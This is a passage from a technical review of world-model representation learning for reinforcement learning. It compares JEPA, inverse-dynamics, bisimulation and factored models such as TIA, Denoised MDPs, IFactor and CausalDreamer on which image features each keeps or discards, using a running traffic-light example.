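The theorem applies to each observation separately, so action 1 could mean "left" in one image and "right" in another. If the actions' effects change smoothly across observations and the set of observations is connected, the numbering must be the same everywhere, and a few labelled actions are then enough to identify which action each number refers to. Schur also proposes a training loss based on the theorem but reports no experiments with it.

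Unlike CRAFT, his result treats each observation separately, so it allows drivers to react to exogenous features such as the traffic light, which matters for real recordings. But it requires the drivers' habits to be scattered in every situation. At a red light, where a driver can wait or go, the videos would have to include one driver who always waits and one who never does.

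## What reward-free training loses

An encoder that ignores the clouds may also ignore the traffic light, which the cart needs to see. The cart cannot change the light, so training an inverse model does not require the encoder to store it. If the light also changes unpredictably, training a forward model does not require this either.

### Relevant features outside the agent's control

Many reward-free methods assume that this problem does not arise. Levine and colleagues do not try to learn the exogenous state, because they assume it is irrelevant for control. *CF-JEPA* likewise treats anything the agent cannot influence as a distractor and plans without it. Inverse models also leave out what the agent cannot influence, even when nobody intends this. In the moving-dot tests of *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, inverse modelling located the dot under every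 kind of background noise, but it failed when the scene contained further dots worth representing.

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* measured what reward-free training loses in a simple game where the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. Each encoder was trained on 50,000 transitions from random play, then frozen while an agent learned the game from its codes. The agent using the encoder from a one-step inverse model learned more slowly and ended with a lower score, and a decoder could not locate the fruit precisely from that encoder's codes. An encoder trained to predict the next code from the current code and the action captured both the paddle and the fruit, because the fruit falls predictably.

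The paper proves that ideal forward prediction keeps enough information for every reward that depends only on the state. A footnote gives an exception, which applies to the traffic light. Suppose a new coin flip sets the light's colour at every step. If the penalty depends on the colour when the cart arrives at the crossing, the current colour is useless, because the next one is independent of it. But if the penalty depends on the colour when the cart sets off, the current colour determines the best action even though it contains no information about the next image. A forward model can then omit the light without predicting any worse, but the cart loses reward as a result.

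### Varying predictability while relevance stays fixed

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tests this case in isolation. Each scene is a 12 × 12 greyscale image. A 3 × 3 patch in one corner shows a single bit, and the background is a wave pattern that moves in a fixed, fully predictable way. The bit is either controllable (the action toggles it) or exogenous, and either relevant or irrelevant to reward. When it is relevant, the agent earns 1 if its action matches the bit and 0 otherwise.

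An exogenous bit keeps its value from one step to the next with probability $p$, which Pendharkar can set anywhere from 0.5 (a coin flip) to 1 (no change). This alters how predictable the bit is but not how relevant it is, since the reward rule stays the same. A JEPA might respond to $p$ because storing an unpredictable feature adds to the forward loss, as with the randomly moving dot in the sensorimotor world model. If the encoder stores the bit as $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, the added error is on average

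$$4p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2.$$

This is $\varepsilon^2$ for a coin flip, $0.36\,\varepsilon^2$ at $p = 0.9$ and zero at $p = 1$. The calculation does not use the reward.

Pendharkar trained the same encoder architecture with six objectives, so any difference in what the codes contain should come from the objective:

- Reconstruction redraws the image from the code.
- Plain JEPA predicts the next code from the current one.
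- Action-conditioned JEPA also gives the predictor the action.
- Controllability-based JEPA adds a model that predicts the action.
- Inverse dynamics also learns from predicting the action, and Pendharkar tested it with both random and informed actions.
- Reward-grounded JEPA adds reward labels.

To test whether an encoder had kept the bit, Pendharkar first trained a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the bit from the frozen codes. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, and the bit counts as retained at 0.75 or above.

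A linear probe can miss information that the code stores in a more complicated form. Pendharkar therefore also estimated the mutual information between the code $z$ and the bit $c$,

$$I(z;c) = H(c) - H(c \mid z),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It shows how much uncertainty about the bit disappears, on average, when one sees the code. For a fair bit the maximum is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The estimate comes from a small network that learns to match codes with their bits. It is a lower bound, so it can understate what the code contains.

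The bit could also be missing because the encoder has collapsed and lost everything. The effective rank tests for this by counting, roughly, how many directions the codes use. Let $\sigma_i$ be the singular values of the matrix of codes, which measure how far the codes extend in each direction, and let $w_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$. Then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i\Bigr).$$

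It equals $k$ if the codes extend equally in $k$ directions, and 1 if they all lie along a line.

### What each objective kept

With random actions and a coin-flip bit, all four reward-free predictive objectives lost the exogenous, relevant bit. Their probes scored 0.51 to 0.52, and the estimated mutual information was 0.00 nats. Their codes had an effective rank of 38 to 42, so they contained plenty of other information. Reward-grounded JEPA had a probe score of 1.00 and an estimated mutual information of 0.69 nats.

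The table gives the probe's accuracy for all four kinds of bit, averaged over three runs. The inverse-dynamics row comes from recordings of an agent that could already do the task. With random actions, the accuracy for inverse dynamics in the last column was 0.52.

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
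| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Action-conditioned JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Controllability-based JEPA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, informed actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Reward-grounded JEPA | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Reconstruction kept every bit, including the distractor. Pendharkar's patch fills 9 of 144 pixels, and the scene contains little else to store. *Small Features Matter* warns that pixel reconstruction can favour irrelevant features over small but important ones, so it may do worse in a busier scene.

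Reward grounding kept both relevant bits and discarded both irrelevant ones. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* offers a theoretical reason by proving that a JEPA trained with an additional label must give different codes to observations whose labels differ, so the choice of label determines which distinctions the codes keep. But if a customer later started paying for the lamp's colour, the codes would not contain it. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* describes this as the opposing worry, that reward reduces a representation to the minimum a policy needs.

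The traffic-light argument does not explain the whole table. Plain JEPA also lost the controllable bits, as expected, since it does not receive the action and cannot predict a toggle. But action-conditioned JEPA has the information it needs to predict the next value, and its probe was still at chance. Controllability-based JEPA averaged 0.67 only because one of its three runs reached 1.00. Some of these failures probably come from short training (4,000 steps) or the dominance of the moving background. The same causes may have contributed to the losses in the last column.

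### How far the result goes

Changing $p$ gives better evidence that unpredictability matters. In a 32 × 32 version of the scene, plain JEPA scored 1.00 when the bit never changed and 0.61 when it was a coin flip. Reconstruction scored 1.00 throughout. The bit was equally relevant at both settings, so irrelevance cannot explain JEPA's lower score on the coin flip.

Increasing the code size from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised plain JEPA's accuracy on the main environment only from 0.51 to 0.56. This fits the calculation above, in which storing an unpredictable bit adds the same error regardless of code size.

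Reward labels helped even when they were scarce. The probe scored 0.72 with 1% of transitions labeled, 0.77 with 2% and 1.00 with 5%. With 20,000 training transitions, 2% is 400 labels. But each label is unusually informative here, because the reward is 1 exactly when the action matches the bit, so the action and the reward together reveal the bit. If a penalty arrived long after the cart had ignored a light, a label would give much less information about which part of the image mattered.

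The results were less clear in a second environment, a grid world with a drifting background. Plain JEPA again scored 0.51, but action-conditioned JEPA averaged 0.61 and inverse dynamics 0.60, with large differences between runs. Pendharkar attributes this to the random actions happening to carry some information about the bit. That seems unlikely, since a chance correlation over 20,000 random transitions is typically about $1/\sqrt{20{,}000} \approx 0.007$. Some encoders may instead have kept a trace of the patch that training did not remove. In support of this, action-conditioned JEPA averaged 0.16 nats of mutual information, and 75% readout accuracy requires only 0.13.

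The effective rank in the grid world was only about 3 because the images are simple. A value this low would normally suggest collapse, but reconstruction kept the bit perfectly with an effective rank of 3.3.

All these features are single bits in tiny synthetic images, and Pendharkar makes no claim about large pretrained models or about how often such features occur. A real traffic light is also much more predictable than a coin flip from one camera frame to the next. If a light changes with probability 0.05 per frame, the correlation between its present and later colour is 0.9 after one frame and $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ after 20. A model that predicts the next frame might therefore keep information about the light's colour, while one that predicts 20 frames ahead would be more likely to drop it.

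### Actions from someone who knows the task

Inverse dynamics kept the exogenous, relevant bit when the recorded agent acted randomly 20% of the time and otherwise chose the best action. If the random choices are split equally between the two actions, the action matches the bit 90% of the time. Nothing else in these scenes reveals the action, so an encoder without the bit has an average prediction loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Storing the bit reduces this to about 0.33. If the agent always acts randomly, the loss is 0.69 with or without the bit.

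This rescue relies on task information even though the training data contain no rewards. The informed agent matched its actions to the relevant bit because that earned reward, so its behaviour shows which feature matters. The encoder lost the irrelevant exogenous bit, which the agent had ignored.

Informed actions do not always help. In the fruit-catching game, the inverse encoder could still fail to encode the fruit even when the recordings came from the best policy, probably because the paddle's movement already reveals the action, so the fruit's position adds nothing to the prediction.

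A model that predicts an expert's action from the current image alone avoids this problem, because it is not given the result of the action. Imitation is therefore probably safer than inverse modelling for extracting task information from expert recordings, provided the expert could see the feature and responded to it.

### The case for dropping unpredictable detail

Pendharkar accepts that JEPAs drop unpredictable detail by design, and that this helps them scale and ignore irrelevant texture. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) also argues against spending capacity on texture and lighting that may be irrelevant to any action. In a small linear test from *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026), a reconstruction-based encoder's score fell to zero as noise increased, and even random projections did better.

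*H-JEPA* shows that dropping detail can improve planning. It stacks several JEPAs, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. In a task where a four-legged robot walks through a maze, the higher levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the pose of its legs, which move too fast to predict over long periods. A three-level model succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 18% for a single level. Part of the gain came from the more abstract codes. When the planner used only the bottom level's forward model but measured the distance to the goal in a higher level's codes, success rose to as much as 31%. The bottom level still kept the pose of the legs, which the robot needs for walking.

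The same paper found that prediction can discard far too much. On varied videos of real robots, a model without an inverse loss kept the fixed background instead of the robot, and its plans were no better than leaving the arm still. *MotionJEPA* (2026) likewise found that LeWM planned much worse when each recording had its own fixed wood-texture background.

Prediction can even favour an exogenous feature over a controllable one. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM on a scene where the agent must move a red ball to a target without hitting a white ball that bounces around by itself. The correlation between distances in code space and distances between ball positions was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.001 for the red one. A probe might still recover the red ball's position, but the planner relies on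 distances between codes, which hardly reflected that position.

### Unpredictable features that help to predict others

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, reply directly to Pendharkar that a JEPA may keep an unpredictable traffic light if its colour helps to predict something else. Their theory assumes that the regulariser fixes how much information the code can hold and that prediction errors are Gaussian. An ideally trained JEPA then represents the set of features $S$ that maximises

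$$I\bigl(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\bigr),$$

where $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values of those features at time $t$. The set has to fit the code's capacity.

Suppose the code can hold two bits. The light is a coin flip, and a cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now and stops if it is red. Together, the light and the cyclist predict one bit of their own future, which is what the cyclist does next. Two independent cloud features that each keep their value with probability 0.85 predict about 0.39 bits each, or 0.78 in total, so the model should keep the light and the cyclist. If that probability is 0.9, the clouds' total rises to 1.06 bits and the model should keep the clouds instead, even though the light is just as relevant to the cart as before.

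Levy and colleagues tested the idea with two photographs and a small light in one image. At each step one photograph changed, and the light determined which one with a probability they could adjust. The light's next colour was always random, with even odds. Averaged over three runs, a probe read the light from the codes more accurately when the light had more influence on the photographs. In another test, making one pair of photographs more predictable weakened the representation of a second pair whose behaviour had not changed. Whether a JEPA represents a traffic light may therefore depend on unrelated things in the street. The codes in these tests had only three dimensions, so the results show the direction of the effects but not how large they would be in a realistic model.

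The theory is consistent with Pendharkar's conclusion when a feature predicts only reward, as in the cart's original street, where the traffic light affects only the penalty. On a real road, other vehicles obey the light, so encoding it can help a JEPA predict their movement.

A representation can also keep a feature because the feature changes what the agent can do. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies agents that maximise empowerment, a measure of how reliably different ways of behaving lead to different futures. Such an agent learns two representations, one of which merges two states if every action in one state has a counterpart in the other with the same outcomes. This representation separates a locked door from an open one, even if chance decides which the agent finds, because the open door lets the agent reach more places.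 It merges red and green for a traffic light set by a coin flip, because the cart can physically reach the same places on either colour and only the penalty differs.

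## Using reward to pick out the relevant part

When only the penalty distinguishes red from green, an encoder has to learn from the penalty to keep them apart. Bisimulation does this by merging only states that match in their rewards and transitions. The slightest difference in reward keeps two states apart, which makes the test fragile when the rewards and probabilities are estimates. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, use a distance instead, building on their 2004 work on finite MDPs. Apart from constant weights on the two terms, the distance between states $z_1$ and $z_2$ is

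$$d(z_1,z_2)=\max_a\Bigl(\bigl|r(z_1,a)-r(z_2,a)\bigr|+\gamma\,W_d\bigl(T(\cdot\mid z_1,a),\,T(\cdot\mid z_2,a)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later differences count for less. $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It uses $d$ to measure that distance, so the formula defines $d$ recursively.

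### Distances between cart states

Suppose the cart stands at the crossing and the light is a coin flip at every step. Driving earns 1 on green and −1 on red, and waiting earns 0. Consider two states that differ only in the light's colour. Each action leads to the same distribution of next states from both, so the second term is zero. The rewards for waiting are equal and those for driving differ by 2, which gives

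$$d(\text{red},\text{green})=\max\bigl(|0-0|,\;|{-1}-1|\bigr)=2.$$

Bisimulation therefore keeps the coin-flip light that forward models could omit.

A different argument shows that states that differ only in their clouds are at distance zero. Let $D$ be the largest distance between two such states. Both states earn the same rewards. After the same action, we can pair up their possible successors so that each pair again differs only in its clouds, so the Wasserstein term is at most $D$. Then $D \le \gamma D$, and because $\gamma < 1$, $D$ must be zero.

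By the same argument, all states merge when the reward is constant. Let $D$ now be the largest distance between any two states. The reward term is zero for every pair, so again $D \le \gamma D$ and $D = 0$. All states therefore share one code, whatever the cart's position, the light or the clouds. This is the result by Efroni and colleagues about an agent that has seen only zero reward, restated in terms of distances.

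*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduces Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains an encoder with a loss that pushes distances between codes to match the bisimulation distances between states. Because DBC does not reconstruct the image, storing the clouds does not lower its loss.

Practical versions usually compare the rewards that the current policy earns instead of taking the maximum over actions, which can hide a relevant feature. A policy that drives half the time at the crossing earns an average of 0.5 on green and −0.5 on red, so the distance between them is 1. A policy that always waits earns 0 on both, so the distance is 0. An encoder trained on data from the second policy can merge the two colours before the agent has tried driving on green.

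### Bisimulation without the reward term

*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to world models that plan from images. It starts from DINO-WM, which predicts the features of DINOv2, a frozen, pretrained image encoder. These features encode the background, so a new background at test time can spoil the plan. *JEPA-Bisim* adds a small trainable encoder that compresses the features of each of the 196 image patches from 384 numbers to 32.

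They drop the reward term so that the model can still learn without a task. For two codes $y_1$ and $y_2$ from different recordings, with actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ and a forward model $g$, the bisimulation loss is

$$\Bigl(\|y_1-y_2\|-\gamma\,\bigl\|g(y_1,a_1)-g(y_2,a_2)\bigr\|\Bigr)^2.$$

Dropping the reward affects the exact distance in the same way as making the reward constant. The only bounded solution is zero, so a perfect fit would give every image the same code. Toso and colleagues acknowledge this collapse and prevent it by adding a term that requires the codes to vary. What their encoder keeps therefore depends partly on which kinds of variation this term requires.

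Toso and colleagues say that the bisimulation loss alone only partially removes irrelevant variation. The regulariser relies on the assumption that the direction with the most variance in the pretrained features mainly encodes background and layout, so it requires variation only in directions that such slow features do not dominate. In another scene, the dominant direction might well encode something relevant, such as a large vehicle blocking the road.

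The results are nevertheless encouraging for changed backgrounds. In a maze task with 50 trials on the original background, DINO-WM succeeded in 80% and the new model in 78%. Across five visual changes, including moving dots, DINO-WM's success rate fell by an average of 21.5% relative to its own baseline. The new model's rose by 3.1%, which is small enough to be chance. When DINO-WM was trained on randomised backgrounds, its success rate fell by only 7.8%, but it fell by 22% on a strong colour gradient outside the training range. The new model's success rate did not fall on that gradient.

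On Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, the new model succeeded less often than DINO-WM on the original background (36% against 48%) but more often under the changes (about 33% against 25% on average). The changes reduced the new model's success rate by 7.8% in relative terms, and DINO-WM's by 47.6%. An encoder trained from scratch was much less robust in the maze, so the pretrained features evidently contributed to the robustness too.

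Toso and colleagues also bound the difference in expected planning cost between two states in terms of their bisimulation distance. Their bound grows in proportion to the planning horizon $T$, while earlier bounds that use reward grow as $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which never exceeds 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. They attribute this difference to the absence of task rewards in their method.

### A task model and a distractor model

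A world model can use reward to separate the relevant features of an image from the rest without discarding the rest. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) built such a model on Dreamer, an agent that learns to reconstruct images and predict rewards, then trains its policy on imagined trajectories. They first trained Dreamer in three sizes to make a simulated cheetah run. Size hardly mattered when the background was plain. All three models did worse with a complex background, but larger models did better than smaller ones, which suggests that the background was using up capacity.

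A representation trained only to predict reward can leave out information the agent needs to act well. Fu and colleagues give the example of a humanoid rewarded for moving forward. The position of its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the best action may require knowing the pose of its whole body.

Their method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), divides the state into a relevant part $s^+$ and an irrelevant part $s^-$. It assumes that

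$$T(z'\mid z,a)=T(s^{+\prime}\mid s^+,a)\,T(s^{-\prime}\mid s^-,a),\qquad r=r(s^+).$$

The action can affect both parts, $s^+$ and $s^-$, unlike in an Ex-BMDP. The lamp on the cart can therefore go into $s^-$ with the clouds, while the cart's position and the traffic light go into $s^+$.

A task model learns $s^+$ and a distractor model learns $s^-$, by maximising

$$J^+=\ln q(o\mid s^+,s^-)+\ln q(r\mid s^+)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}^+,$$

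$$J^-=\ln q(o\mid s^+,s^-)+\lambda_O\ln q(o\mid s^-)-\lambda_R\max_q\ln q(r\mid s^-)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}^-.$$

The first term in each line trains the two models to reconstruct the image together. Each model outputs a full image, and a learned mask sets how the two are mixed at every pixel. The KL terms penalise differences between the code inferred from the new image and the code predicted from the previous step.

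The term with $\lambda_R$ is adversarial. A separate network learns to predict the reward from $s^-$, while the distractor model learns to make that prediction fail. The term with $\lambda_O$ trains the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image by itself. Without this term, $s^-$ could stay empty and the task model would have to store everything, as in Dreamer. The policy receives only $s^+$ as input.

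Fu and colleagues tested TIA on block-moving tasks with similar-looking distractor blocks, and on control tasks with driving videos in the background. TIA did better than Dreamer, DBC and a version of Dreamer that predicted actions instead of reconstructing images. The network trained to predict reward from $s^-$ did about as well as always guessing the average reward, so the adversarial loss had worked. TIA also beat a later version of Dreamer on Atari games, where nobody had added the distractors by hand.

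The two weights need careful tuning. If $\lambda_O$ is too large, the distractor model can take over reconstructing the image and remove relevant features from $s^+$. The best settings differed between control tasks, although one setting worked across the Atari games. TIA handled new background videos when it had trained on other videos, but did worse when it had trained only on random noise.

### Crossing controllability with relevance

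Denoised MDPs, from 2022, divide the relevant part again. Wang and colleagues use three blocks, which I will not number but call by letters: $u$ for what the agent needs to control, $v$ for uncontrollable features that affect the reward separately, and $w$ for everything irrelevant to reward. The first two evolve independently and contribute separate amounts to the reward:

$$T(u'\mid u,a)\,T(v'\mid v),\qquad r=r_u(u)+r_v(v).$$

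The block $w$ may depend on $u$ and $v$, but neither depends on $w$. The policy uses only $u$. A customer's tip that depends only on the weather can go into $v$, because no action changes it. The traffic light has to stay in $u$ with the position, because its penalty depends on whether the cart crosses.

The loss again includes terms for reconstructing the image and predicting the reward. It also penalises the information in each block, with the heaviest penalty on $u$. Moving a feature from $u$ to $v$ or $w$ therefore lowers the loss if the model can represent it equally well there. These penalties replace TIA's adversarial network.

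Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on RoboDesk, a simulated robot at a desk, and on variants of the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks. They found that both methods separated signal from noise in some scenes. In others, TIA stored the robot's position as noise and the background as signal, found no noise when sensor readings were imperfect, and failed to ignore camera movements. Wang and colleagues' model separated the parts correctly in these cases. It also helped predict joint positions, a task that involves no control.

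These demonstrations show that the extra structure can help, but *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) later reported that Denoised MDPs performed only moderately with distractors and varied more between runs.

### Four blocks that may interact

IFactor, the 2023 method by Liu and colleagues, gives each of the four combinations of controllability and relevance its own block. Write $A$ for controllable and $R$ for relevant, with a bar for "not", and let $s^R$ stand for both relevant blocks together. The blocks evolve as

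$$\begin{aligned}
&T(s^{AR\prime}\mid s^R,a), && T(s^{\bar AR\prime}\mid s^R),\\
&T(s^{A\bar R\prime}\mid z,a), && T(s^{\bar A\bar R\prime}\mid z),
\end{aligned}$$

where $z$ is the full state. The irrelevant blocks may depend on anything in the previous state, while the relevant ones may depend only on each other. Wind that pushes both the cart and the clouds therefore causes no difficulty. It belongs in a relevant block, and the clouds can respond to it from an irrelevant one.

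The three models sort the features of the street differently:

| Feature | TIA | Denoised MDP | IFactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | Task model | $u$ | Controllable, relevant |
| Traffic light | Task model | $u$ | Uncontrollable, relevant |
| Weather that only changes the tip | Task model | $v$, hidden from the policy | Uncontrollable, relevant |
| Lamp colour | Distractor model | $w$ | Controllable, irrelevant |
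| Clouds | Distractor model | $w$ | Uncontrollable, irrelevant |

IFactor defines relevance using the total discounted reward from the current step onward, $R_t$, because a variable may affect the reward only later. A variable is relevant if it carries information about $R_t$ once the previous relevant state and the latest two actions are known. It is controllable if it carries information about the latest action once the previous state is known.

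The training loss turns both tests into mutual-information terms. Leaving out the conditions for brevity, IFactor maximises

$$\begin{aligned}
&\ln q(o\mid z)+\ln q(r\mid s^R)-\sum_i\beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}_i\\
&\quad+\lambda_1\bigl[I(R_t;s^R)-I(R_t;s^{\bar R})\bigr]+\lambda_2\bigl[I(a;s^A)-I(a;s^{\bar A})\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

Each block has its own weight $\beta_i$. The first bracket moves information about reward into the relevant blocks and out of the others, and the second does the same for information about actions. The policy receives both relevant blocks.

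Liu and colleagues prove that observations, actions and rewards identify all four blocks, each up to an invertible function. Besides the structure above, the theorem has two conditions:

- The latent state and a residual $\eta_t$, which covers whatever else affects future reward, determine the image and $R_t$ through a smooth function with a smooth inverse.
- The derivatives of this function vary enough from state to state that they do not all lie in a smaller subspace, and their pattern of zeros is compatible with that of the learned model.

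The second condition excludes linear functions, whose derivatives are the same everywhere. The first is probably harder to meet with a camera. A van that hides the traffic light violates it unless the future reward reveals the missing information. The theorem also assumes that latent variables influence one another only with a delay. A camera that takes one frame per second can violate this assumption, because a light can change and a car can respond between frames.

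In simulated data that met the conditions, each learned block predicted its true counterpart with an $R^2$ of 0.97 or more. Some also weakly predicted other blocks, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.25. Denoised MDPs and several general methods for finding latent variables did worse.

A second test used a game in which a cart balances a pole. The image also contained a green light that the agent could change and a second cart and pole that it could not. IFactor put the balancing cart's position in the controllable, relevant block and the angle of its pole in the uncontrollable, relevant one. The agent does influence the pole, but a push affects it one step later than the cart, so it counts as uncontrollable under IFactor's one-step definition. A policy that used only the controllable block would therefore lack the pole's angle.

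On control tasks with video backgrounds, noisy sensors and shaking cameras, IFactor generally did better than TIA, DBC and Denoised MDPs, but on RoboDesk it only matched Denoised MDPs. When Liu and colleagues trained new RoboDesk policies on different combinations of the learned blocks, the two relevant blocks together worked best. Leaving one out removed necessary information, and adding irrelevant blocks slowed learning.

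### Adding the split to a pretrained video model

TIA, Denoised MDPs and IFactor train their world models from scratch. *CausalDreamer*, from October 2026, adds the four categories to a large existing model. That model has a tokenizer, which turns each video frame into 64 vectors of 64 numbers, and a dynamics model with 350 million parameters, which predicts the vectors of future frames. The tokenizer learned only to reconstruct frames, so its vectors mix features from all four categories.

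CausalDreamer keeps the tokenizer frozen and converts its vectors $v$ into four equal groups. All four conversion networks receive the whole frame, but only the two for controllable features also receive the previous action. A reward predictor $h$ uses only the two relevant groups, and a decoder $Q$ reconstructs the tokenizer's vectors from all four. The loss is

$$\mathbb E\,\|Q(y)-v\|^2+0.1\;\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{CE}\bigl(h(y^{AR},y^{\bar AR}),r\bigr)\bigr],$$

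where $y$ contains the four groups and CE is the cross-entropy error in predicting the reward. The four groups together have the same shape as $v$, so the existing dynamics model can learn to predict them without any change to its architecture.

The paper compares planning with the original model to planning with the modified one. A score of 0 is no better than random actions, and a score of 1 is as good as an expert. The averages for changed tasks are calculated from the individual task scores.

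| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks from the training data | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Two with a changed background | 0.088 | 0.246 |
| One with a changed object | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| Three with a changed maze | 0.432 | 0.377 |
| Four new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

The gains are largest when appearance changes, which fits the method's purpose. Changing the maze alters where the agent can go, and the new model did worse every time. The small gain on the familiar tasks is weaker evidence, because about 70% of it comes from one task, turning a spinner with a finger. Extra training alone didn't produce the gain. A control model with the same amount of further training on the original vectors scored 0.167, though it was tested on only ten starting conditions per task instead of 20.

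A more direct test changed only the background and kept the simulated movements and rewards identical. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the codes fell into the irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding half of the tokenizer's vectors. The split therefore moved most of the background change out of the relevant groups, but about a quarter remained.

The other half of the split has less support. Giving the action to a network does not force its output to describe controllable features, and the paper does not test whether the output describes them. TIA and IFactor penalise reward information in the irrelevant groups, but this paper's loss does not. Once the dynamics model is in use, all four groups can depend on the action, and the model's reward predictor can use all four.

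### Task labels in place of rewards

A model can learn what matters from task labels as well as from rewards. Zheng and colleagues study recordings with several tasks, where each task variable $m_i$ might indicate whether a delivery succeeded or whether a person in an image wears a hat. They object that methods such as IFactor fix the blocks in advance, while real recordings may contain an unknown number of tasks that stop, restart and overlap.

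The first theorem shows how to identify which tasks belong to which parts of a recording. It divides the recording into short segments of at least two steps and treats a task as a common effect of the actions that serve it. Suppose a delivery succeeds only if the cart collects the parcel and later crosses on green. If we know that the delivery failed, learning that the collection went well makes a mistake at the crossing more likely. Knowing the shared outcome makes the two segments dependent.

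The theorem states that two segments share a task exactly when their states remain dependent given the task's value and the states immediately before and after each of them. Knowing the neighbouring states blocks any influence that only passes from one moment to the next. The theorem assumes that the data contain no accidental independence. On a data set of sports videos with overlapping interactions between players, the method had a mean average precision of 0.25, where 1 is perfect, and the alternatives reached at most 0.12.

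Zheng and colleagues study the latent variables within one time step, and count a variable as linked to a task whenever the task's value changes with that variable. They first show that, under their conditions, a model that fits the observations and the tasks with no preference for fewer links will link each task to at least as many variables as the task truly depends on. This guarantees only the number of links, so the learned variables may still mix relevant features with irrelevant ones.

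For example, let $p$ be how far the cart has entered the crossing, $l$ the brightness of the red light and $c$ the cloudiness, and let the task measure the danger, $m = p\,l$. A model could learn the three codes

$$y_1=p,\qquad y_2=l+c,\qquad y_3=c.$$

It loses no information, but it must calculate the danger as $m = y_1(y_2-y_3)$, which links the task to all three codes. A model with the codes $p$, $l$ and $c$ needs only two links.

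The second theorem adds a sparsity constraint, under which the learned model can have no more links in total than the true model. The codes linked to a task are then an invertible function of the truly relevant variables alone. In the example, this excludes the mixture of light and clouds. The proof shows that every true link must have a counterpart in the learned model, so a model with no more links than the true one cannot have extra ones. In practice nobody knows the true number, so Zheng and colleagues use a penalty that favours few links.

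The theorem's condition on the patterns of non-zero derivatives is stronger than it looks, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as mild and almost always satisfied. A model could also store the danger $p\,l$ as one code and the position as another. If $p$ is never zero, this loses no information, and the task needs only one link. A sparsity penalty would favor this model, even though the linked code does not determine $p$ and $l$ separately. The theorem excludes the model because the derivatives cancel exactly, which makes the condition fail at every point.

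The experiments on simulated data, where one fifth of the latent variables were relevant, agree with the theorem. A model with the sparsity penalty recovered most of the information in those variables and little about the rest. In generated images of cats, changing the code for "wearing a hat" or "wearing glasses" mainly altered that attribute. Without the penalty, the cat's colour changed too. The image results were judged by eye because the true latent variables of such images are unknown.

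Zheng and colleagues describe the result as needing no additional information, but the theorems treat the task variables as observed. These labels serve the same purpose as rewards in IFactor. If the tasks are unknown, they must first be inferred, and the theorems do not guarantee that this will succeed. The labels also depend on how the recorded agent behaved, because in this model the state affects a task only through the actions. For example, if a delivery driver never looks at the traffic light, the recorded data will contain no link between the light and the delivery, even if looking at it would have helped.

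### When reward is rare, changes or misleads

Reward is least informative at the start of training, when the agent rarely earns any. The bisimulation distance shows how weak the signal can be. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the destination, after which the episode ends, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. If the cart is one stop away, driving earns 1 and finishes the trip. If it is two stops away, driving earns 0 and leaves it one stop short. The finished and unfinished trips are themselves 1 apart, so the distance between the two starting states is

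$$1+0.9\times1=1.9.$$

Each additional stop multiplies this distance by 0.9. On a longer road, the states 20 and 21 stops from the destination are only $0.9^{19}\times1.9\approx0.26$ apart, so an encoder with modest errors could merge them.

*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) points out that many real tasks have rewards that are mostly zero or constant. TIA has a related problem. Fu and colleagues found that its adversarial loss was less effective early in training, when a random policy's rewards are sparse and noisy. The distractor model could then take over. They suggest starting with a large $\lambda_R$ and raising $\lambda_O$ slowly, but expect performance to drop if rewards stay very sparse.

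*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) replaces reward with controllability in the bisimulation distance, to capture the effects of actions over time without choosing a fixed number of steps to look ahead. The encoder can then learn before the agent has received any reward, but it would presumably represent red and green lights the same way again, since the cart cannot change the light.

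A second problem appears when the task changes. Reward-grounded JEPA and encoders trained by bisimulation may have dropped a feature that only the new task needs, such as the lamp's colour. TIA, IFactor and CausalDreamer are less likely to drop it because their parts must jointly reconstruct the input. The lamp should still be somewhere in the code, although the old policy does not receive it. Using it requires retraining the reward predictor and the policy, and Fu and colleagues note that TIA has no way to change what counts as relevant at test time.

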